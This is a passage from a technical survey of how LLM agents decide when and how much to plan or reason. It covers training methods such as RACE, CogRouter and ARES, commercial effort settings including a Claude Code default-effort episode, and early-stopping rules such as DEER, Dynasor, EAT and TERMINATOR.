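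If each achievement earns one point, the planner scored about 2 points more per game than its twin and used 836 more tokens. A penalty of 0.001 points per token would subtract roughly 0.8 points for those extra tokens, so planning would still raise the agent's net score. A penalty of 0.005 would subtract about 4.2 points, more than the planner gained. The break-even penalty is a little over 0.002 per token. An agent facing the higher penalty should therefore plan much less, keeping only the plans that help most.

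Penalties reduced planning in both experiments, but by different amounts, so the results conflict less than they seem to. An agent can lower a per-token penalty by writing shorter plans, but it can avoid a penalty for frequent planning only by planning less often. The early experiments also combined several penalties, so it is hard to tell which one stopped the planning. In the SAAS experiments, a uniform penalty on searches had also backfired.

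It is harder to explain why the agent's scores held up as it planned less. If its plans were why it outscored its twin, cutting them should have lowered its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent absorbs planning into its ordinary behaviour and needs to write less of it down. If so, the plans helped mainly during training, and the twin scored lower because it had learned less from the same games.

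Testing the trained planner with planning disabled would help separate these explanations. The published comparison tests each agent only in the mode in which it was trained. If the planner's score barely fell without planning, a developer could train an agent to plan and then turn off most of its planning.

Training can also reduce planning when planning isn't penalised. PPO includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting version, and developers choose its strength. Paglieri and colleagues tried five values. At 0.05, the weakest, the agent ended up writing a single plan at the start of each game and never revising it. At 0.3, the strongest, it stayed so close to its starting version that it kept attempting invalid actions. Values from 0.1 to 0.2 worked about equally well.

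The weakest setting, 0.05, may not have caused the collapse on its own, because Paglieri and colleagues list the same value for their main training runs, in which the agent kept replanning. They ran the five-way comparison without the usual warm-up, a period in which the size of each training update rises gradually, and its absence may have contributed.

### Finding the thoughts that later actions need

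Paglieri and colleagues' examples placed plans at random steps, so the agent had to learn when to plan entirely through reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, instead build evidence about timing into the examples. Their method, RACE, applies to all reasoning before an action, not only plans.

They started by testing how long a thought stays useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, removed all the reasoning after a certain turn and had the model generate each later action again. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others allowed the model to recover the right action for several turns. Generating actions repeatedly is expensive, so RACE uses a cheaper measure. For each action in the run, it calculates

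d = ℓ(with the thought) − ℓ(without the thought)

where ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of that action. If d is small, the model would probably have taken the same action anyway. RACE goes through the run from the second turn onwards and deletes a thought only if d stays below a threshold for the current action and every later one. A thought that contributes nothing now but matters five turns later therefore stays in.

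The shortened runs become the fine-tuning examples. During reinforcement learning, RACE repeats the procedure on the agent's own successful runs. When it can delete a thought, it stops the reward from strengthening that thought and trains the model to end its reasoning immediately at that turn.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RACE cut reasoning tokens by 32% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and by 80% on WebShop. Success was about the same or better. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, RACE used fewer reasoning tokens per run than AdaptThink, another method for skipping needless thinking (1,900 versus 2,381), but succeeded on fewer tasks (65.1% versus 68.7%).

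RACE tests whether the model would repeat a particular action, not whether the run would still succeed, so it counts a thought as necessary even when the thought leads to a different but equally good action. It also checks for needless thoughts only in successful runs, which contain little evidence about what thoughts could have made the failed runs succeed.

### A separate policy that calls the planner

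In Paglieri and colleagues' agent, the same model decides whether to plan, writes the plan and acts on it. Labiosa and Hanna (*When to Plan*, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) instead had a separate small policy decide whether to plan. Their agents solve navigation and movement tasks and contain no language model, so the researchers could measure that decision with far fewer confounding factors.

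The agent can choose its next action immediately, using a "reactive" policy made of four neural networks, or it can use a planner. The researchers trained the reactive policy to imitate the planner on half of the tasks, so it is competent on those but unreliable on the rest. The planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm, with an accurate model of the world. It can make a short, medium or long plan, which the agent then carries out in full.

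Planning and acting both take time, and the agent aims to reach the goal as quickly as possible. Each action takes one unit of time. A plan of k steps takes αk units to make and another k to carry out, with α normally set at 0.5. A 10-step plan takes 15 units, while 10 reactive steps take 10 but may go the wrong way.

The separate policy receives only the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a score for how uncertain the reactive policy is, along with the same information from recent decisions. In tasks with continuous movement, the uncertainty score measures how much the four networks' outputs differ. In other tasks, it is the entropy of their averaged prediction. A high score suggests that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, where planning is more likely to help.

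After reinforcement learning, this policy beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. The times below include both planning and acting, so lower is better:

| Environment | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Share of reactive choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 77% |
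| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 20% |

This comparison includes fixed planning strategies, which were missing from the comparison of trained Crafter agents. The benefit of letting the policy choose varied widely across tasks. In Fetch, where a robot arm reaches around obstacles, the learned policy took less than half as long as the best fixed strategy. In DoorKey and Navigation, it saved less than a tenth of the time. DoorKey has clear stages, such as fetching a key and opening a door, and a medium-length plan probably fits them well enough to leave little room for improvement.

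Planning badly could be worse than not planning. In Box Push, an agent that always made short plans took 306.1 units, more than twice as long as one that always reacted. A box in the wrong corner can make the task impossible, and a short plan does not extend far enough ahead to avoid that.

Labiosa and Hanna also removed each piece of information in turn. The average time across the five environments rose from 24.1 units to 43.5 without the recent history and to 36.8 without the uncertainty score. Removing either of the other two made much less difference, and in Box Push the policy did better without the distance to the goal. At least in these tasks, knowing whether the agent had been making progress mattered more than knowing how unsure it was.

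The conditions are easier than a language-model agent's because the planner's model of the world is accurate, nothing else in the environment moves while it plans, and half the tasks are familiar by design. Language models also lack such a ready-made measure of their own competence. Labiosa and Hanna argue that building the decision about when to plan into the language model, as Paglieri and colleagues do, makes it less adaptable, but they did not compare the two designs.

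Another of their experiments supports the idea that an agent can learn from its plans until it no longer needs them. In three of the environments, they let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's actions. As it improved, its uncertainty fell and the separate policy invoked the planner less and less, until the agent acted entirely without plans. Paglieri and colleagues suspect something similar happened in Crafter, but here the researchers could observe the reactive policy becoming competent.

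Raising α, the penalty for planning, from 0.1 to 5 made the policy plan less often but hardly changed the mix of short, medium and long plans. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the policy had learned when to plan but not how long a plan to make. Their test with random errors in the agent's movements suggests that it could adjust length to some extent. Even a little randomness cut long plans from about 20% of choices to 5%, since errors build up while the agent follows a long plan without looking again.

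## Choosing how hard to think at each step

An agent that can only write a plan or skip it cannot think briefly. In ScienceWorld, an agent that needs a thermometer may first have to work out which rooms to search and in what order. If it later finds a door locked, it may only need to review what it has already tried. Once it has opened the bathroom door, it just has to walk through. In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use this kind of task to argue that agents should choose among several depths of thinking at every step, and their system, CogRouter, has four.

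### Four levels of thinking

At each step, the agent writes the number of a level, then thinks in the format for that level, then acts:

| Level | What the agent writes before acting |
|---|---|
| 1. Instinctive response | A fixed sentence stating that it has finished thinking |
| 2. Situational awareness | The current state, the available actions and a reason for its choice |
| 3. Experience integration | The same, plus the goal and a reflection on its recent actions |
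| 4. Strategic planning | The same as level 3, plus an assessment of each candidate action |

The levels come from ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's theory of human cognition, in which a skill begins as deliberate reasoning and becomes automatic with practice. The prompt at each step includes the agent's recent observations and actions but not its earlier thoughts, so a level-4 "plan" guides only one action, whereas the Crafter agent kept its plan until it wrote another.

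To teach the format, Yang, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o complete tasks in 500 environments each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and kept the successful trajectories. For each step, they picked a thinking level at random and had GPT-4o write reasoning at that level that led to the action it had already taken, so each level appeared in about a quarter of the examples. Like the random planning intervals in the Crafter training games, these examples teach a model how to think at each level but not when to use it.

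Having GPT-4o choose the levels for fine-tuning, instead of assigning them at random, worked better at first. After fine-tuning alone, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on an average of 54.0% of tasks with GPT-4o's choices and 46.3% with random ones. But GPT-4o had favoured the two middle levels. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on its choices used level 3 on 92% of ALFWorld steps and never used levels 1 or 4. It succeeded on 87.5% of tasks there, compared with 92.5% for the model that started from random levels.

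### Why ordinary training drifts to the deepest level

An agent that starts with a balanced mix of thinking levels can lose that balance with further training. When Yang, Ye and colleagues continued training with GRPO, the agent ended up using level 4 on 76.8% of ALFWorld steps. With GiGPO, a variant that compares steps taken from the same state, the share was almost the same on ALFWorld and more than 90% on ScienceWorld.

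They blame how these methods assign credit. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task in the right format and 0 otherwise, and GRPO credits every step of a successful trajectory equally, including steps where the agent thought deeply without needing to. Like SR2AM's reward, this one has no term for length.

Their own method, CoPO, compares the four levels at each step of a successful trajectory. It keeps the observation and the action fixed, generates a thought at every level, and measures how confident the model is in the action after each thought:

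C = average log-probability of the action's tokens, given the thought

It then turns the four confidences into shares of the credit:

z = (C − average C of the four levels) / standard deviation of the four

share = exp(2z) / sum of exp(2z) over the four levels

Each level's advantage is its share multiplied by the advantage of the whole trajectory, so the level that makes the action most likely gets the most credit. CoPO skips this comparison for failed trajectories and keeps the usual penalty.

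RACE uses the same average log-probability to find thoughts an agent can do without, but it also checks whether a thought helps with later actions. CoPO considers only the current action, which is reasonable because CogRouter's agent never sees its old thoughts again.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between thoughts, a problem it also causes in GRPO. If C is −0.1 after a level-1 thought and −0.2 after each of the others, level 1 gets well over 90% of the credit. It would get the same share if the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.1, even though the four thoughts would then be practically equivalent. At many routine steps, chance may therefore decide which level the training favours.

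It is also unclear why shallow thinking is selected so often. The formula doesn't reward brevity, so level 1 is selected only if its fixed sentence makes the action more likely than the longer thoughts do. The longer thoughts have an advantage because the prompt that produces them includes the action they are supposed to lead to. Yet the trained agent used level 1 on 55% of ALFWorld steps. When Yang, Ye and colleagues also applied the comparison to failed trajectories, that share rose to 83%. They say this is because level 1 produces lower confidence and so receives lighter penalties. But if level 1 generally produced lower confidence, it should not be selected so often in successful trajectories.

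### What CogRouter gained

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 test tasks from each benchmark, with tokens averaged per task:

| Training | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld tokens | ScienceWorld success | ScienceWorld tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ReAct prompt | 50.5% | 666 | 2.5% | 1,645 |
| AdaptThink | 81.5% | 1,372 | 44.5% | 1,314 |
| Random-level examples only | 57.0% | 3,913 | 35.5% | 3,643 |
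| Examples, then GRPO | 83.5% | 4,995 | 53.0% | 3,740 |
| Examples, then GiGPO | 88.0% | 2,956 | 47.0% | 4,603 |
| Examples, then CoPO | 92.5% | 1,739 | 72.0% | 1,543 |

CogRouter had the highest success rate on both benchmarks. It solved only nine more tasks than GiGPO on ALFWorld, but 38 more than the GRPO agent on ScienceWorld. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 81.0% success using 888 tokens, while GiGPO averaged 76.8% using 5,382.

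Yang, Ye and colleagues emphasise that CogRouter used 62% fewer tokens than the GRPO agent, but the GRPO agent had come to think deeply at most steps. An agent fine-tuned on ordinary ReAct-style thoughts used only about a third as many tokens as CogRouter, though it averaged just 40.8% success. CogRouter and the GRPO agent both beat OpenAI's o3, which averaged 64.0%. Both had trained on these two environments, while o3 had only a prompt, so CogRouter's lead over o3 is weak evidence that choosing a thinking level at each step helps.

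Comparing CogRouter with AdaptThink, which can only think or not think at each step, is a better test of whether four levels are worth having. With Qwen, AdaptThink used fewer tokens than CogRouter, but its success rate was 19 points lower. AdaptThink was also trained with a different reward, which included a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share of steps without thinking. The gap could therefore come from the reward rather than the number of levels, and separating the two effects would require a two-level version of CogRouter.

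The ablations suggest that part of the gain does not depend on measuring confidence well. Yang, Ye and colleagues replaced the average log-probability with three other measures:

| Measure of confidence | ALFWorld success | Level 1 on ALFWorld | ScienceWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 92.5% | 55.0% | 72.0% |
| Highest log-probability of any token | 89.0% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
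| Lowest log-probability of any token | 81.5% | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| Entropy | 79.0% | 73.9% | 70.0% |

On ScienceWorld, even the worst of the replacement measures beat GRPO by more than 14 points. CoPO trains on four versions of every successful step instead of one, and this extra training may account for much of the difference, though it also made training take 32% to 59% longer. The choice of measure mattered more on ALFWorld, where two of the replacements did slightly worse than GRPO. The version that relied on the least likely token used level 1 almost everywhere and lost 11 points, which suggests that the deeper levels help at some steps.

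The trained agent thought most deeply at the start. In ScienceWorld, it used level 4 on 21.9% of opening steps, which later fell to 6.8%, while level 1 rose from 48.5% to 94.8% by the end. Yang, Ye and colleagues also report that the agent thought deeply more often on longer tasks, using level 4 on 7.6% of steps in short tasks and 22.4% in long ones. This second finding is less certain, because the percentages for short tasks are identical to those given elsewhere for ScienceWorld as a whole, and one of the two sets is probably mislabelled.

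### A small model that sets the effort

CogRouter requires retraining the agent, but many models already have effort levels that a developer can change without retraining. *ARES* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate model, called a router, to choose the level before every step. The router, a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, reads the task history, writes a few sentences about how hard the next step looks, and picks low, medium or high effort for the agent, gpt-oss-20b.

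Training the router requires examples of the right level for each step, and nobody can observe that directly. Trying every combination is out of the question, since three levels over ten steps already give 59,049 of them. Yang, Hou and colleagues therefore labelled one step at a time:

1. They collected successful trajectories, using high effort when they generated their own, and preferred the ones with the fewest steps.
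2. At each step, they ran the agent three times at every level, with the history up to that point held fixed.
3. They chose the lowest level that produced the reference action all three times. For tool calls, the tool and its key parameters had to match. For searches, another language model judged whether two queries meant the same thing.
4. GPT-5 wrote a short explanation of why the chosen level was right, and the router learned to produce the explanation followed by the level.

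Like RACE, this procedure checks for the same action rather than an equally good one, so it will sometimes label a step as harder than it is. It can also label a step as easier than it is, because each test starts from a history in which everything has gone well, and the labels therefore contain no examples of recovering from a mistake.

Low effort was enough for 57% of the steps in the customer-service examples. But an agent that used it throughout completed only 35.0% of the retail tasks, compared with 54.8% at high effort. A task succeeds only if every important step goes right, so a minority of hard steps can determine whether most tasks succeed.

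### What Ares saved

Yang, Hou and colleagues tested the router on three benchmarks. In TAU-Bench, the agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by looking up and changing records. BrowseComp-Plus is the fixed-collection search benchmark, and WebArena consists of working copies of shops, forums and other websites. The last column compares the agent's total reasoning tokens under Ares with those at constant high effort:

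| Tasks | Low | Medium | High | Ares | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench retail | 35.0% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 54.8% | 35% |
| Retail, after reinforcement learning | 35.0% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53% |
| TAU-Bench airline | 32.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Airline, after reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% | 85% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 8.0% | 34.0% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 42% |
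| WebArena | 37.4% | 42.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% | 45% |

The saving of "up to 52.7%" in the abstract is the retail result after reinforcement learning. The airline saving was larger, but a router was unnecessary there because constant medium effort matched Ares's score of 42.0% and used fewer reasoning tokens in total, about 98,000 compared with 133,000. A developer would have found this by trying the three effort settings.

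Success fell on BrowseComp-Plus, and on the airline tasks before reinforcement learning. It also fell when Yang, Hou and colleagues used the router with gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that the router had not been trained with. On the retail tasks, that model scored 65.2% with Ares, compared with 67.8% at high effort, and the saving shrank to 23%.

These changes are all too small to mean much. Judging by the token totals, the test sets had about 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks, 150 searches and 129 web tasks, so Ares and constant high effort never differ by more than about four tasks. There may be no loss, but a real loss of several percentage points could easily go undetected in tests this small.

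On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent saved tokens mostly by taking fewer steps. The average run fell from 55.4 steps to 36.5, while reasoning per step fell only from 220 tokens to 185. The router also writes three to five sentences per step. The token counts appear to leave these out, and they probably exceed the 35 tokens saved per step, although the router is a much smaller model. With effort always set to low, the agent stopped after an average of 4.6 steps and answered 8.0% of the questions correctly.

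Large models did not do well as routers without training. On the retail tasks, the agent scored 40.0% when GPT-5 chose the effort levels and 46.1% when Gemini 3 Pro did, compared with 43.5% when the levels were random. Both large models saved far more tokens than Ares because they chose too little effort. They had not been trained on where this agent fails, whereas the Ares router learns this from its labels. The explanations also seem to help, since a router trained to output only the level scored 51.3%, 3.5 points less than the full version.

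### Paying for effort only after a success

Ares got its best results with reinforcement learning. The router receives 5 points for a completed task, minus a penalty averaged over all steps, where a low-effort step counts 0.2, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. A failed task scores zero, with no effort penalty. If failed tasks were also penalised for effort, the router could raise its score by choosing low effort on hard tasks and letting them fail. SAAS avoids the same problem by penalising excess searches only after a correct answer.

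This reward still allows some failures in exchange for less reasoning. An agent earns 4 points per success if it always uses high effort and 4.8 if it always uses low effort, so success rates of 60% and 50% would earn the same average reward, 2.4 points. A router that maximised this reward perfectly could therefore lose as much as a sixth of its successes. No such loss occurred on TAU-Bench, perhaps because too much reasoning had been hurting the agent. On the airline tasks, the router's share of high-effort steps fell from more than half to below 20%, while success rose.

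The penalty for effort also lets GRPO learn from tasks that every attempt completes, because successful attempts that use less effort earn higher rewards. Yang, Hou and colleagues discarded the tasks that every attempt failed. Of the tasks that every attempt completed, they kept the 30% whose rewards varied most.

The router distributed effort differently from CogRouter. In WebArena it mostly chose low effort for the first few steps, such as opening a forum, and chose high effort more often as the pages and the history grew longer. High effort was most common when the agent went back from a wrong page or revised its plan. CogRouter's agent started with its deepest thinking and became more automatic. The tasks differ enough to explain this, since a ScienceWorld agent has to decide where to look first, while a web agent often starts with an obvious click. A fixed rule such as "think first,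 then act" would suit ScienceWorld but not WebArena.

### Effort settings in commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models with an effort setting or something similar. It works on the same principle as the levels in Ares, but the user normally sets it once and the model does the rest. These are the current settings for some of the models, with "extra high" standing for the level that both OpenAI and Anthropic write as xhigh:

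| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low, medium, high, extra high, max | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | The same, plus none | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low, medium, high, extra high, max | High |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low, medium, high, extra high, max | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low, medium, high, extra high, max | Medium |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low, medium, high, extra high, max | Medium |

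OpenAI, like Anthropic, describes the setting as guidance on how much to think. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a Claude model at low effort still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. The levels are not comparable even across one company's models. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5.

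On Claude models, the effort setting affects actions as well as thinking. At lower effort, the model makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one, which can leave an agent with less evidence. Anthropic says that when Haiku 5.5 is working from a long agent prompt, low effort makes it more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early.

Within the chosen level, the model decides on each request whether to think and how much. According to Anthropic, in a series of tool calls the model usually does most of its reasoning on the first request after a new user message. It may not think at all on later requests that only process a tool's result, even at the highest levels. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. This resembles CogRouter's pattern more than Ares's, and it could be a weakness in tasks where the hard decisions come late. Anthropic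 does not say how well the model's choices match how hard each step is.

Developers can also vary the effort themselves. Anthropic suggests that an agent's software could ask the model to think hard at planning steps and answer directly at routine ones, though asking for direct answers does not reliably reduce thinking on Haiku 5.5. Several recent Claude models accept a new effort level with each message, which a router like Ares would need.

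How a developer changes the effort level affects the bill. An agent's context grows with every step, and providers store the processed text so that the model need not process it again. Yang, Hou and colleagues give this as a reason for switching effort levels rather than models. But on Claude, changing the effort setting for the whole request can make the stored text unusable. In an example from Anthropic, lowering the level from medium to low made the system store 3,546 tokens again. Setting the level for a single message avoids this.

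### What the companies say about each level

Anthropic gives its own assessments of the trade-offs between effort levels, mostly in words. It says that high effort already provides most of the capability gain on Fable 5.2, that gains above it are uneven, and that maximum effort often adds little over extra high. On Opus 4.7, it says, maximum effort can lead to overthinking on some less demanding tasks. It rates Sonnet 5 at medium effort as roughly equal to Sonnet 4.6 at high. In its training material, Anthropic makes the broader claim that a frontier model at reduced effort often outperforms an older one at maximum effort. It gives no scores by level for any of these claims and advises developers to measure several levels on their own tasks.

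Yang, Hou and colleagues found that additional reasoning brought diminishing returns on an open model. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-20b used an average of 223 reasoning tokens per task at low effort, 1,198 at medium and 8,756 at high. Moving from low to medium effort raised success by 12.3 points for about 1,000 extra tokens, while moving from medium to high added 7.5 points for about 7,600 more. The larger gpt-oss-120b at medium effort beat the smaller model at high effort, scoring 62.0% with 972 tokens. This agrees with Anthropic's claim about stronger models at reduced effort, although it is a single comparison and the larger model uses more computation per token.

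Most people never change the reasoning-effort setting, so they get the default, which can change without their noticing. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, most OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to none. A developer who moved to GPT-5.1 without choosing a level would have switched reasoning off.

### The lower default in Claude Code

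Anthropic tried a smaller reduction in 2026 and then reversed it. It had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its coding agent, with high effort as the default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

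Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible with a startup notice and a selector, but most people stayed at medium. On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of Claude's desktop version and of Cowork, a related product, could not change the default. Anthropic restored high effort in Claude Code on April 7 and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". It later set the default for Opus 4.7 one level higher, at extra high.

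Two other faults make it hard to tell how much damage the lower default did. From March 26 to April 10, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. One of its tests later showed a 3% drop from that instruction, and the company withdrew it on April 20.

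Neither fault can explain the complaints made before March 26, so the lower default is their most likely cause. But Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems users described, and the company has not published success rates for the two settings. On April 24, Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". All three problems had occurred by then, and it is unclear from the remark which was responsible. The incident is good evidence that many users preferred to wait longer for better work, but weaker evidence of how often medium effort made a hard task fail.

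The bug also shows why an agent may need its earlier reasoning. CogRouter can discard each thought after one action because its tasks are short and simple enough for the list of observations and actions to suffice. In a long programming session, an agent may not be able to tell from an earlier edit why it was made. Deleting the reasoning did not save money either, because each deletion changed the stored context and the system had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

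Anthropic has since returned to medium as the default effort level with Opus 5.5, a stronger model. This is one level lower than the default for Opus 5. Medium may be a better default now than it was in March, since extra effort barely helped even Opus 5 in Weinberger and Hozez's tests.

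## Stopping a stretch of reasoning before it ends

A stopping rule monitors the reasoning as the model writes it, so it can respond to what the model has worked out so far, unlike an effort level, which a developer or a router picks before the reasoning starts. Researchers developed most of these rules on single questions with one final answer. An agent makes a new decision at every step, so a rule for agents has to detect whether the next action is already settled.

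### How early answers settle

Stopping early saves little unless models often keep reasoning after their answer is fixed. To test whether they do, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. They counted a new answer only if it lasted for several sentences. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 reasoning tokens on average.

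Those averages combine four kinds of task with very different results:

| Task | Queries in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 867 |
| Maths questions with numeric answers | 77% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 856 |

On maths questions, reasoning usually changed the answer, so skipping it would be risky. Choosing a tool is the task closest to an agent's work, and reasoning almost never changed which tool the model picked. But the test measured only that choice. An agent must also decide how to use the tool, and the wording of search queries changed in more than a third of cases.

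The token counts appear to cover only queries in which the answer changed. When the answer never changed, all of the reasoning came after the model's first choice, so the 760-token figure may understate the total waste. The pattern also held on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, AIME 2026 (a competition) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), where 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the last change.

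A real stopping rule could not save all of this, because nobody can tell which change is the last until the reasoning is complete. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed early stopping point by keeping only the first 20% of the steps in complete reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Of the questions the model had originally answered correctly, 60.8% stayed correct on MATH-500 and 35.1% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

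The best stopping point varied widely between problems. On about three quarters of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the model could give the right answer at some early point, but it could do so within the first half of its reasoning on only 11. On at least three problems, it was right only if stopped early, because it later abandoned the correct answer. Stopping at the ideal point on every problem would have cut computation by 40% and raised accuracy by 11%, but finding those points required the answer key, which is not available to a practical stopping rule.

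### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER, Yang, Si and colleagues' own rule, looks for words such as "Wait", which often mark the point where a model is about to recheck its work or try something else. At each of these points, DEER replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. It then calculates the model's confidence in this trial answer:

C = average of p over the tokens of the answer

where p is the probability of the most likely token at each position. If C is above a threshold, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise DEER discards the trial answer, and the reasoning continues as if nothing had happened.

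The average can hide uncertainty about a crucial token in a long answer. Suppose nine of an answer's ten tokens are brackets and symbols, each with a probability of 0.99, and the other is a crucial digit with a probability of 0.60. C is then 0.951, far higher than the digit's probability.

In the version published in 2026, Yang, Si and colleagues tested DEER on 11 models and 10 benchmarks. It shortened the reasoning by an average of 19.1% to 80.1%, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. The token savings are large and consistent, but some of the accuracy gains come from only a few questions. In the first version of the paper, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 56.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 by solving two more of the 30 problems. The 14-billion-parameter model solved two fewer of the 40 problems on another competition, AMC 2023.

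The 32-billion-parameter model's gain on GPQA Diamond was larger, from 48.5% to 59.1%, but the scores on that test are hard to interpret. The smallest model scored 5.6% with full reasoning and 6.6% with DEER, while guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so many of its responses must have lacked a readable answer. If the larger model sometimes had the same problem, part of its gain may have come from finishing its answers rather than from avoiding mistakes.

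Confidence is also more informative in some models than in others. Yang, Si and colleagues noticed that the Qwen3 models were overconfident, so for them DEER also requires the model to end its thinking on its own after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested each condition alone on MATH-500. Accuracy was lower with the confidence score than with the model's own decision to end its thinking.

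### Answers that stay the same

Dynasor relies on repetition instead of probabilities. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, developed it after finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of about 2,700 tokens on AMC 2023 problems but could usually give the right answer after 830. The software interrupts the reasoning at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, with a sentence announcing that the answer has suddenly become clear. The model fills in an answer, and the software calculates

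C = share of the last w answers that match the latest one

The model stops once C reaches a threshold. Dynasor ignores any answer followed by a word such as "wait" or "hmm", because such words suggest doubt. Like DEER, Dynasor does not keep the trial answers in the reasoning.

Hao AI Lab, which developed Dynasor, reports that the method cuts token use by up to 29% at similar accuracy on distilled DeepSeek models. On the full R1 model, it cut token use by 24% on AMC problems but only 12% on the harder AIME problems. A stopping rule should cut less on harder problems, because more of the reasoning is needed.

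A repeated answer predicts the model's final answer, but Fu and colleagues point out that it does so whether the answer is right or wrong. Repetition can also mislead when a model is partway through a long calculation. Three matching answers 64 tokens apart cover only 128 tokens of reasoning, and the model may repeat a guess because it has not yet reached the step that would correct it. Requiring more matches makes this less likely but delays every exit.

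### Entropy that has stopped changing

Both rules have to generate trial answers, which takes time. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first token after the end of the thinking. After each paragraph of reasoning, it appends the marker that ends the thinking and measures the entropy H of the model's next token, which is how widely the model spreads probability across the possible tokens. It then removes the marker and lets the model continue. H usually starts high, falls as the model works, and levels off at about the same point as the model's accuracy.

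To detect the levelling off, EAT keeps a running mean M and a running variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + α·H

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

With α at about 0.2, V measures how much the entropy has varied over roughly the last five paragraphs. The model stops when V falls below a threshold.

EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than a fixed budget on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without losing accuracy. It performed about as well as a confidence score based on a five-token trial answer, with a fifth of the computation. Wang and colleagues also used a different, smaller model to calculate the entropy from the reasoning text. They could use a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 4-billion-parameter model saved at least a minute on each of three AIME questions given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

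EAT often failed to stop a model early on GPQA questions it could not solve, because its entropy never settled and it reasoned until the budget ran out. Wang and colleagues left these questions out of their main GPQA results, so the savings on a realistic mix of questions would be smaller. They say any rule that waits for the model to become confident or stable has this weakness, and suggest adding a second rule that stops the model when progress stalls. Fu and colleagues similarly argue that it may be reasonable to give up when a model's answers keep changing after a lot of work.

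### Learning where the answer arrives

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, trained a small network to recognise when a reasoning model has reached its answer, instead of choosing a signal by hand. They collected about 110,000 complete reasoning traces from each model they studied. A second language model marked the point in each trace where the reasoning model first worked out its final answer. The network is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a new output. It takes the model's internal state at every token and predicts whether that point has passed. The model stops reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

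TERMINATOR shortened the reasoning of four models by an average of 14% to 55% on maths, coding and science benchmarks. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no other method tested had both shorter reasoning and higher accuracy. On MATH-500 problems, it cut Qwen3-8B's average response time from 32.7 seconds to 14.1. In the same comparison, Dynasor saved many tokens but lost significant accuracy, even though it stopped the reasoning only after eight matching answers.

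The network's training data under-represent the long, winding reasoning that hard problems tend to produce. For Qwen3-8B, Nagle and colleagues left out about a quarter of the examples because the second model could not find a clear first arrival in them. These examples had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for those they kept.

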